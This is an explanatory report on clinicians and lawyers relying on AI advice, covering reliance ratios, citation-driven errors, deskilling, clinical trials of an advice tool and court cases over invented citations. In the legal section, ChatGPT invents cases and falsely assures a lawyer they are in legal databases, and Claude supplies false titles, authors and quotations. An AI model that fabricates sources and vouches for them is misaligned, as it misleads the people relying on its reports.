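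Some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the answers, because no group did so without CORA or with only a textbook. The researchers also chose the questions from those for which CORA had rated its evidence as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the original set. They did not test how doctors respond when CORA gives an answer despite finding little evidence.

An average like 82.6% mixes the errors the tool corrected with those it caused. Two ratios separate them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the doctor was initially wrong and the tool right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the doctor was initially right and the tool wrong.

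RAIR = cases in which she switched to the tool's right answer ÷ all cases in which she was first wrong and the tool right

RSR = cases in which she kept her right answer ÷ all cases in which she was first right and the tool wrong

The full results for CORA, worked out from the study's totals, look like this:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor first right | 473 decisions, of which 467 ended right | 48 decisions, of which 31 ended right |
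| Doctor first wrong | 171 decisions, of which 110 ended right | 44 decisions, of which none ended right |

RAIR was therefore 110/171, or 64.3%, and RSR was 31/48, or 64.6%. Always following the tool would give an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and always ignoring it would give the reverse. Tossing a coin at every disagreement would give about 50% on both. The doctors scored higher than that on both, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but when they were right and the tool was wrong, they still switched to the wrong answer about a third of the time.

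The doctors changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but only 17 of these changes count towards RSR. In the other six cases, CORA had agreed with the doctor's right answer, so wrong advice cannot have caused the change.

Although the two ratios were almost equal, the doctors gained 110 right answers and lost far fewer, because CORA was right in 171 of the disagreements that mattered and the doctors in only 48. If those numbers had been reversed, doctors with the same habits would have gained about 31 right answers and lost about 61. RAIR and RSR describe how doctors respond to advice. Whether those responses help or harm depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the doctors, so a hospital needs to know both the ratios and the relative accuracy.

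According to the table, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The doctors would have scored higher if they had copied all its answers, because they rejected correct advice 61 times. This suggests that human checking does not always improve on the tool's advice, though the doctors were answering examination questions and had no patient to examine.

The table shows 44 decisions in which CORA gave a wrong answer to a doctor who had also been wrong, and the doctor did not reach the right answer in any of them. Doctors caught CORA's errors only on questions they had already answered correctly by themselves. Relying on doctors to catch errors is therefore a poor safeguard when they consult a tool because they don't know the answer.

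### Citations that appear to support a wrong answer

Citations are meant to solve this problem by giving doctors something to check the answer against. Before making their final choice, the doctors in the CORA study rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. The table shows the two ratios separately for cases where the doctor had rated at least one passage as supportive and cases where the doctor had not.

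| | At least one passage rated supportive | No passage rated supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93/121 (76.9%) | 17/50 (34.0%) |
| Kept her own right answer (RSR) | 8/23 (34.8%) | 23/25 (92.0%) |

Doctors almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they thought a passage supported it, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

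It was reasonable to take the passages seriously. On the questions that three doctors had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time if most of them found a supportive passage, and 65.8% of the time if they didn't. Support is therefore evidence of accuracy, but a doctor who relies on it will miss the wrong answers that seem supported. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the passages in such cases were often on the right topic but didn't establish the answer. For example, a passage on the right disease and drug can seem to confirm a dose it never mentions.

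These figures come from very few decisions. Only 23 involved misleading answers, so each one moves that rate by more than four percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. Up to three doctors answered the same question, so there may have been fewer than 23 different misleading answers. However, the interval for the cases without support starts at 79.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

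It is less certain that the citations caused the doctors to switch. The researchers relied on each doctor's own rating of the passage, given after she saw CORA's answer, instead of assigning supportive passages at random. A doctor who was already unsure of her choice may have found both the answer and the passage convincing, and might have switched without any passage. A doctor who had decided to switch may have read the passage generously to justify it. The answer key could also have contained mistakes, in which case a passage supporting a correct answer would have been counted as supporting a wrong one. Researchers could rule out most of these explanations by randomly pairing right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant or missing citations, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

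But the doctors in this study had an advantage over ordinary users, because they had to rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, before they could go on. Doctors in daily practice often leave the sources unopened. The researchers also withheld the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so nobody could follow a passage because it came from a famous source. The doctors still often accepted wrong answers that seemed to have support, and those who see only a link to a respected journal may well accept more.

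### Experience and time pressure in pathology

In their experiment on tumour cells, Rosbach and colleagues also used a tool that made its own mistakes. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts' estimates improved on average with the tool, but pathologists often need to know only whether tumour cells exceed 25% of the sample, the minimum for one type of genetic test. On that question the experts did worse overall with the tool, because its advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements but overturn 38 right ones.

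The 38 overturned judgements are 7% of all 560 assessments. In the CORA study, doctors gave up 35% of their right answers, but that figure looks so much larger because it covers only cases in which the doctor was right and the tool wrong. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency. An expert who estimates 24% one day might well say 27% two weeks later without any advice, and the experiment had no second round without AI to show how often that happens.

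The experts assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown. They overturned 19 correct judgements with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of about 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. Under time pressure, they also moved further towards the AI's figure in general. A countdown on a screen doesn't fully reproduce the pressure of a crowded clinic, and 38 cases are too few to exclude an effect on how often experts abandon a correct judgement.

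As in the mammography experiment, more experienced experts relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, such as from under five years to between five and ten. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, and having the AI made them more confident. A doctor's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she needs to check the AI's estimate, since the AI may have caused that confidence.

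### Does reliance weaken the skill needed to check?

If doctors mostly catch the errors they could have avoided on their own, the value of their checking depends on keeping that ability. The best-known evidence that they may lose it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

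Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland between September 2021 and March 2022. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centres introduced the AI software in late 2021. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the difference.

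According to the press release on Scimex, the researchers themselves stressed the limits of this observational study. The patients examined before and after the software arrived were different people, and the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds were still 31% lower once the software was in use. But the researchers could adjust only for what they had recorded. A heavier workload or a change in which patients doctors referred might explain some of the drop. All four centres adopted the software, so there was no centre without it for comparison.

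Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn, so the doctors' habits may have changed instead. A doctor used to waiting for the software to draw a box on the screen may search less actively without it. Budzyń and colleagues describe an effect on "endoscopist behaviour" in their conclusion, which fits a change of habit at least as well as it fits the "deskilling" in their title. A doctor could probably regain a habit by working without the software for a few weeks, while a lost skill might require retraining.

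Newer evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal" about AI in colonoscopy. Software that repeatedly shows a doctor the growths she would have missed could plausibly teach her to see them. Both findings could be right if doctors rely on the software in the first months and learn from it over the following years, or if some centres use it in ways that keep doctors searching for growths themselves. There are too few studies to accept one result and ignore the other.

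Even if the Polish result is correct, most patients may still benefit from the software as long as it is switched on and works well. Sánchez cites two randomized trials in which it raised the share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. These gains of about 14 and 9 points are larger than the 6-point loss in Poland. The loss would affect patients whose doctor works without the software, and perhaps also those with a growth that the software fails to mark.

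For a chatbot the balance could be different, because its users have to judge each answer themselves and can't leave that to a second test. Suppose the doctors in the CORA study lost a fifth of their ability to answer the questions CORA got wrong. Their first answer would be right in about 38 of those 92 decisions instead of 48. At the same RSR they would catch about 25 errors instead of 31, even though their attitude to the tool had not changed. Nobody has shown that chatbots reduce doctors' knowledge by this much, or at all. Finding growths on video is a different skill from choosing a treatment, so the Polish figure is only a starting point for the calculation.

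Trainees may be at greater risk, because they are still learning the skills that experienced doctors might lose. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students, after a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, worked through a diagnosis with a chatbot. But a single exercise cannot show whether using a chatbot stops students from learning to diagnose. To find out, researchers would have to train some students with the tool and others without it, then test both groups unaided a year or more later. A before-and-after comparison like the Polish one would not work for doctors who have used a chatbot since medical school, because they have never practised without one.

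## Do the benefits justify using a tool before the trials are in?

The doctors who used CORA, the dermatology tool, gave up 23 right answers and corrected 110 wrong ones. Banning CORA until a trial was complete would have prevented those 23 errors but also the 110 corrections. Delay can harm patients too, and how much depends on how good their care is without the tool.

### The case for early use

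Professionals make many mistakes without AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), unaided physicians chose the best treatment, as judged by a five-expert panel, in only 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). Those were hard written cases, but errors are also common in everyday care. For *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues had physicians review the records of visits to Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Their figures imply that clinicians without AI made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. These rates are rough because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error, but even if the true rates were half as high, there would be a lot of room for help.

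Specialists often can't provide that help. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. They often have no senior colleague to consult, so the realistic alternative to AI advice may be no advice.

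AI models also change faster than trials can test them. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled the first patient in their trial of an AI tool at Penda in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026. The tool ran on GPT-4o, and by publication other researchers were testing GPT-5.5. A hospital that accepted only models tested in published trials would always be using old ones.

Some faults also appear only in daily use and don't show up in benchmarks. Penda's staff tested their tool, AI Consult, extensively before giving it to clinicians. But when they watched clinicians at work, they found that alerts arrived too late to be useful because so many people were using the tool at once. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

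Waiting may even lead to deaths, because a silent trial hides a tool's good advice from clinicians as well as its bad advice. In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the other half. One clinician in the second group saw a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart, who later died. The tool had raised several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Nobody knows whether seeing them would have saved the patient. An infant seen by a clinician in the first group also died. The tool had recommended oxygen, but the clinician may not have noticed the alerts.

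### NOHARM: how dangerous is the advice?

Using an AI tool early makes sense only if its advice is better than what patients would otherwise get. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to measure how much harm AI advice could do. They drew 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. They changed any details that might identify someone. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that should not affect the right answer, such as an extra item in the medical history, making 1,000 variants.

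Three physicians independently rated 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. A system made an error of omission if it left out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommended one rated 3 or lower. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the infusion, but more slowly and after preventive drugs.

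The latest version of the benchmark, with tests from May and June 2026, covers 20 language models and four retrieval-augmented clinical tools. A doctor who followed the advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a doctor to notice because an incomplete answer can look complete. Every model also did worse when the researchers changed irrelevant details.

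These rates do not mean that up to a quarter of patients would suffer severe harm. The grading software often counted an action as missing when the tool had only implied it, and the doctor who receives the advice may add what the tool left out.

For comparison, the researchers calculated what would happen if the doctor did nothing. This could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. Wu and colleagues conclude that anyone worried about harm from AI advice should ask "compared with what?", since access to specialists is limited in many places. That is the right question, but doing nothing is an easy standard to beat, because a doctor whose patient is waiting for a specialist can still order tests, start a treatment and look things up. The researchers also tested generalist doctors working as they normally do, which is a fairer comparison.

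### What the doctors left out

Wu and colleagues ran a randomized crossover study, in which each participant works under every condition. They asked 101 board-certified American physicians to write plans for six of the cases each, two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of a plan's actions that experts considered appropriate) with recall (the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included). Both measures gave more weight to actions with more serious consequences.

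F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The physicians wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. But the gains were modest, and physicians with AI scored below many AI systems working alone.

Part of the explanation is that some physicians hardly used the assistant. Seventy-two physicians sent it at least one message, in 222 cases, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case. The rest is under-reliance. The assistant often suggested an action that the specialists had rated as appropriate, but the physician left it out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their plans, including the bad ones, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the original plans or the assistant's advice alone.

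For example, a hypothetical plan with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.4 has an F1 of 0.55. If adding everything the assistant suggests raises the recall to 0.7 but lowers the precision to 0.8 because some of the ideas are poor, the F1 rises to 0.75. It rises because the original plan was missing much more than it got wrong.

Some of the apparent under-reliance may have been sound judgement. Many of the omissions were of counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without recording. The raters also ignored cost. The paediatrician Joel Selanikio, who likes OpenEvidence, told Spichak that following all of its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources".

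The result is consistent with the evidence that doctors accept too much wrong advice. Doctors in the CORA study both accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. Accepting all the advice would have worked for the physicians in Wu's study because GPT-5.4 was mostly right about these cases. It would have failed badly in the Lahore trial, where the advice contained planted errors. A doctor can't tell whether to accept everything a tool advises until somebody has validated it for the task in front of her.

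### A trial that followed the patients

Agweyu and colleagues went further and measured patient outcomes in a trial at 16 Penda facilities between April and July 2025, which enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, so each patient's group depended on which officer they saw. AI Consult read the record as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

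The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with the tool. But in the trial's main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two results can differ because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman regardless of the tool, the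 raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

The table converts the results into failures per 1,000 patients. The first two rows are calculated from the trial's figures. The range in the first row is too narrow because the calculation treats all patients as independent. The third row comes from a separate model the researchers used.

| Analysis | Best estimate with the tool | 95% interval |
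|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2 more failures | 4 fewer to 7 more |
| Adjusted odds, applied to the 2.0% without the tool | 5 fewer | 9 fewer to 2 more |
| Researchers' separate model | 5 fewer | 13 fewer to 1 more |

All three intervals make it very unlikely that the tool raised the failure rate from 20 per 1,000 to 30. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall by half, to 10 per 1,000. The first two intervals exclude a fall that large and the third does not, so a fall by half is unlikely but possible. A smaller benefit, no benefit and slight harm all remain quite possible. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to compare usefully, affecting 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the other.

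Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits without knowing which had used the tool, and they gave better ratings to those that had. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as great for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so better records don't necessarily mean better care. The researchers found no clear improvement in the specific decisions they checked, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or officers diagnosed malnutrition in children. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient.

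Officers also left much of the advice unused. The experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified. So the under-reliance in Wu's written cases also occurs with real patients.

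In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, senior author Bilal Mateen calls the result "reassuring but also sobering". His colleague Alastair Denniston adds that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

### The earlier study of the same tool

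Korom and colleagues had already studied AI Consult at Penda, and their results sound much better. Their study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis, and several of the authors worked there. (It also gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues say it had no role in their trial, which the Gates Foundation funded.)

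Raters who did not know which clinicians had the tool assessed a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). At the follow-up call, 3.8% of their patients did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients. That difference could easily have been due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

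The two studies' findings are more similar than their headlines suggest. In both, reviewers preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool, but patients did not clearly do better. The tool may have reduced errors without helping enough patients for the trial to detect. If it prevented 13% of treatment errors, and treatment failures fell by the same proportion, failures would drop from 20 per 1,000 patients by roughly 2.6. The trial could reliably detect a fall of ten per 1,000, so it could have missed one this small.

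How Penda introduced the tool also mattered. In the first month, clinicians ignored many of the alerts, and the fall in treatment errors was too small to distinguish from chance. Managers then coached them, told them how often they left red alerts unresolved and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Their share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, but the share stayed at about 40% among clinicians for whom the tool ran silently. The later trial added no such incentives. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in its control group may already have learned from the tool, which would have made the groups more alike.

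Patients' reports are also an uncertain guide to quality. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Perhaps patients who got the antibiotic they wanted felt well looked after. If so, a tool that discourages unnecessary antibiotics could improve care but lead more patients to go to another clinic because they were dissatisfied.

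### Two views of what a tool must show

Marzyeh Ghassemi, the MIT researcher, told Spichak that AI had arrived "in an unevaluated, under-regulated way". She sees insufficient evidence that these systems improve patients' outcomes and wants much more research on whether they do. The cardiologist Eric Topol also found very little evidence of better health outcomes in a review of language models, according to Marcus in *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*. The Nairobi trial supports their view, since it tested for such an improvement and did not establish one.

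Adam Rodman, who helped lead the NOHARM research, replies that nobody expects reference material to change outcomes by itself. Before buying a pharmacology handbook, a hospital checks that it is accurate and up to date but does not ask for a randomized trial, and it leaves doctors to decide how to use it. By that standard, the better treatment plans in Nairobi and in Wu's study count as a success, even if nobody can show that they helped patients recover.

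Ghassemi and Rodman disagree less than it seems, because she is discussing what anyone can claim, while he is discussing what a tool should have to prove. A company that says its tool gives patients better care is making a claim about outcomes for which it currently lacks the evidence. A hospital that offers the tool for looking things up does not need to make that claim, but it still needs to know how often the answers are wrong and what its doctors do with them. The comparison with a handbook is weakest for AI Consult, which reviewed every visit and interrupted the officer.

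### A break-even rule

Most decisions about early use have to be made without evidence on outcomes, and the CORA figures suggest a simple rule for making them. By the counts of Chanda and colleagues, using the tool does more good than harm if

110 × harm prevented by an average correction > 23 × harm caused by an average loss

Since 110 ÷ 23 is about 4.8, the tool is worth using unless the average loss does more than about 4.8 times as much harm as the average correction prevents. If the two are equally serious, it is clearly worth using.

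The corrections and the losses may not be equally serious. NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose all 110 corrections prevented mild errors, and 19 of the 23 losses were also mild but four were severe. The corrections would be worth 110 points and the losses would cost 19 + 4 × 24 = 115, so the four severe errors would make the tool harmful overall. These weights don't measure how much patients suffer, because Wu and colleagues chose them to keep the ranking of systems stable. The reverse can also happen, if a tool mostly prevents severe errors and causes mild ones. Counting right and wrong answers cannot distinguish between these tools.

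The figure of 4.8 also comes from one tool and one set of questions. CORA was right in most of its disagreements with the doctors. If it had been wrong in most of them, the threshold could have been as low as 0.5. A hospital needs its own figures, based on the tasks its doctors use the tool for.

The rule treats every error as separate, but users of the same tool can all make the same mistake. If two doctors are each wrong in 5% of cases, independently of each other, a patient who sees both will get two wrong opinions in only 0.25% of cases. If both doctors repeat the answer of a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases, the patient will get two wrong opinions in 5% of cases, and the second opinion adds nothing. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* describes how a retrieval-augmented tool could make such a mistake. Doctors regarded opening a blocked heart artery as obviously right for patients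 with stable chest pain until the COURAGE trial challenged this. For years afterwards, a search would have found more papers in favour of the procedure than against it. A tool that relied on such a search could have given thousands of doctors the same outdated answer.

One advantage of shared errors is that a developer who finds one can correct it for everybody. Using different tools can also help. When Wu and colleagues had one model review another's advice, teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work, probably because the models in a team made different mistakes. A hospital whose doctors all consult one chatbot doesn't have a different model checking the advice.

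The rule also assumes that doctors' own abilities stay the same. Declining skill would raise the losses above 23 even if the tool did not change. The evidence from Penda is more encouraging. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some problems before it pointed them out. But they may partly have learned to write notes that did not trigger a red response, and the study lasted less than three months.

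### When waiting is worth its cost

Early use can also prevent researchers from finding out whether the tool works, a loss to weigh against the benefits. Doctors who depend on the tool are poorly suited to a trial's control group, which has to work without it.

Suppose a hospital believes there is an 80% chance that a tool does one unit of good each month and a 20% chance that it does one unit of harm. The tool's expected benefit is 0.6 units a month. With a six-month trial, the hospital would find out whether the tool was helpful or harmful, and would drop it if it was harmful. Without a trial, the hospital would never find out and would keep using it. The table shows the expected total good over the six months of the trial and the time the tool stays in use afterwards.

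| Time in use after the trial | Everyone uses it now, no trial | Nobody uses it until the trial elsewhere ends | A random half use it during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 12 months | 10.8 | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| 24 months | 18.0 | 19.2 | 21.0 |

If the developer will replace the model soon after the trial, the hospital does best to use the tool at once, because it would have little time to benefit from the trial's results. This is the strongest point in favour of early use, but it assumes that the hospital learns nothing from the trial that applies to the next model. The Nairobi researchers learned that officers ignore good alerts, and a newer model won't necessarily change that. If what a hospital learns remains useful for more than nine months, it does better to give the tool to a random half of its staff than to everyone. In this example, giving it to a random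 half is always better than waiting, because the hospital gets some of the benefit while it learns. Penda introduced AI Consult this way.

The answer changes if the possible harm is greater. Suppose the bad tool does ten units of harm a month instead of one. The hospital should then expect a net loss of 1.2 units for each month that everyone uses the tool before the trial ends. Giving it to only half the staff would also be a mistake, and waiting would be the best choice. A hospital might be in this position if the tool suggests doses of dangerous drugs and nobody has measured how often it is wrong.

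Waiting for the trials also does less harm when there is a good alternative. The doctor who needed a dose for a heart drug could use the chatbot without relying on it, because checking the official label would take only a minute. Waiting could do much more harm when a clinical officer in Nairobi has a sick child in the room and no senior colleague to call. But that officer also has no one to point out when the tool's advice is wrong, which is a serious problem if it has never been tested on such children.

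## What happened when lawyers relied on AI research tools?

Courts have built up a public record of AI errors that medicine lacks, because a lawyer's opponent reads what the lawyer files and gains by finding a mistake in it. When a doctor follows a wrong answer from an AI tool, often nobody finds out. The best-known case in the court record is a lawsuit over a knee injury.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal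 cases. He researched the argument with ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a kind of search engine.

According to Judge Castel (2023) in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue his point, and it did so without citing any cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and it produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. The brief of 1 March 2023 cited six of them. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him, read it for style but looked up none of the cases.

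Within two weeks, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases cited in the brief, and that the few they could find did not support its argument. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. The court could not find the missing cases either, and in April it ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a complaint by another man about an overbooked flight. On 25 May, 85 days after the brief was filed, Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT.

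He had done some checking. He found two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's database. He also searched for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, which was good evidence that the case didn't exist, but he assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. When he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it said the case was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. In a May affidavit he suggested that he had asked before one of the filings, but in a June declaration he said he had asked after the judge threatened sanctions. Either way, the answer couldn't verify the citation, because both came from ChatGPT.

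Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. The court dismissed Mata's claim, Above the Law reports. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had owned up in March. He noted in a footnote that, of the real cases in the brief, only one fully supported the point for which the lawyers cited it, and one other did so in part.

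### What the court decisions can and cannot count

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database held 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it held 2,203 by 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year.

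Most of the American entries concern people without a lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and found that 885 of the 1,492 entries were for people representing themselves and 587 were for lawyers. Entries for lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, traced 38 decisions, of which 21 involved people representing themselves and 10 lawyers.

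These numbers show that the problem is common, but they don't give an error rate. The number of entries is roughly

AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that end in a written decision

and only the result is known. A million AI-assisted filings by lawyers, with invented material in 0.1% of them and a written decision in 36% of those cases, would produce about 360 entries. So would 100,000 filings with invented material in 3.6% and a decision in 10%. The second group of lawyers would be 36 times as error-prone as the first. For the same reason, the figures cannot show whether lawyers are more careful than people who represent themselves.

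In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of respondents said that their offices used AI tools, up from 11% a year earlier. Entries for lawyers then rose almost fifteenfold in a year, from 14 to 207, and the share of offices using AI cannot have grown that much. But each office may have used AI for many more filings, and judges and opponents had learned to look for AI errors. The survey counts offices, so it doesn't show how many filings were prepared with AI.

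The database is also weak evidence of which tool is safest. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) says the data suggest that specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots, but 466 of the 587 American entries for lawyers list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Of the entries that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear more often simply because more people use it.

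Invented cases are the most common error on record, but misdescriptions of real cases are also common. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. An analysis of 3,609 errors, described in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations. The true share of misdescriptions is probably higher, because people notice them only if they read the case.

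The penalties are often small. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the entries for lawyers, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers in that case had deleted the fake citations from their filing but kept the statements of law that the citations were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up and did not accept it as a correction.

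### Where checking failed at large firms and in a judge's chambers

Schwartz had a limited research subscription and didn't know the field, but lawyers with far better resources have since made similar mistakes. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the oldest firms on Wall Street, apologized to a federal judge for about three dozen errors, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). The firm called some of them clerical, but others were reportedly passages attributed to real cases that did not contain them, which a colleague would have missed by checking only that each case existed.

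Latham & Watkins had a similar problem while defending Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in a copyright suit. One of the firm's lawyers had Claude format a reference to a real journal article. The link was right, but Claude supplied a false title and false authors, and the firm's manual citation check missed them. A checker who followed the link would have found a real article on the right subject and might well have checked nothing else.

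In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft, which Claude had written, and pointed them out to him. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations that were missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, The Straits Times reports. A lawyer in *Mata* had also asked a chatbot to check its own work three years earlier.

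Errors in a judge's order are also harder to catch because no opponent sees the order before it takes effect. In a dispute over Mississippi's limits on teaching about diversity, a federal district court issued a temporary restraining order that cited an appeal decision that did not exist. It also misnamed parties, quoted invented passages of legislation and relied on declarations by fictitious people. The court later explained that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have reached the docket. It called the errors clerical, but the appeal court disagreed. On 22 October 2026 the appeal court vacated the later injunction and sent the case to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). A judge normally receives an order from the clerk before it goes out, so either the judge did not read this draft closely or somebody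 issued it before he could.

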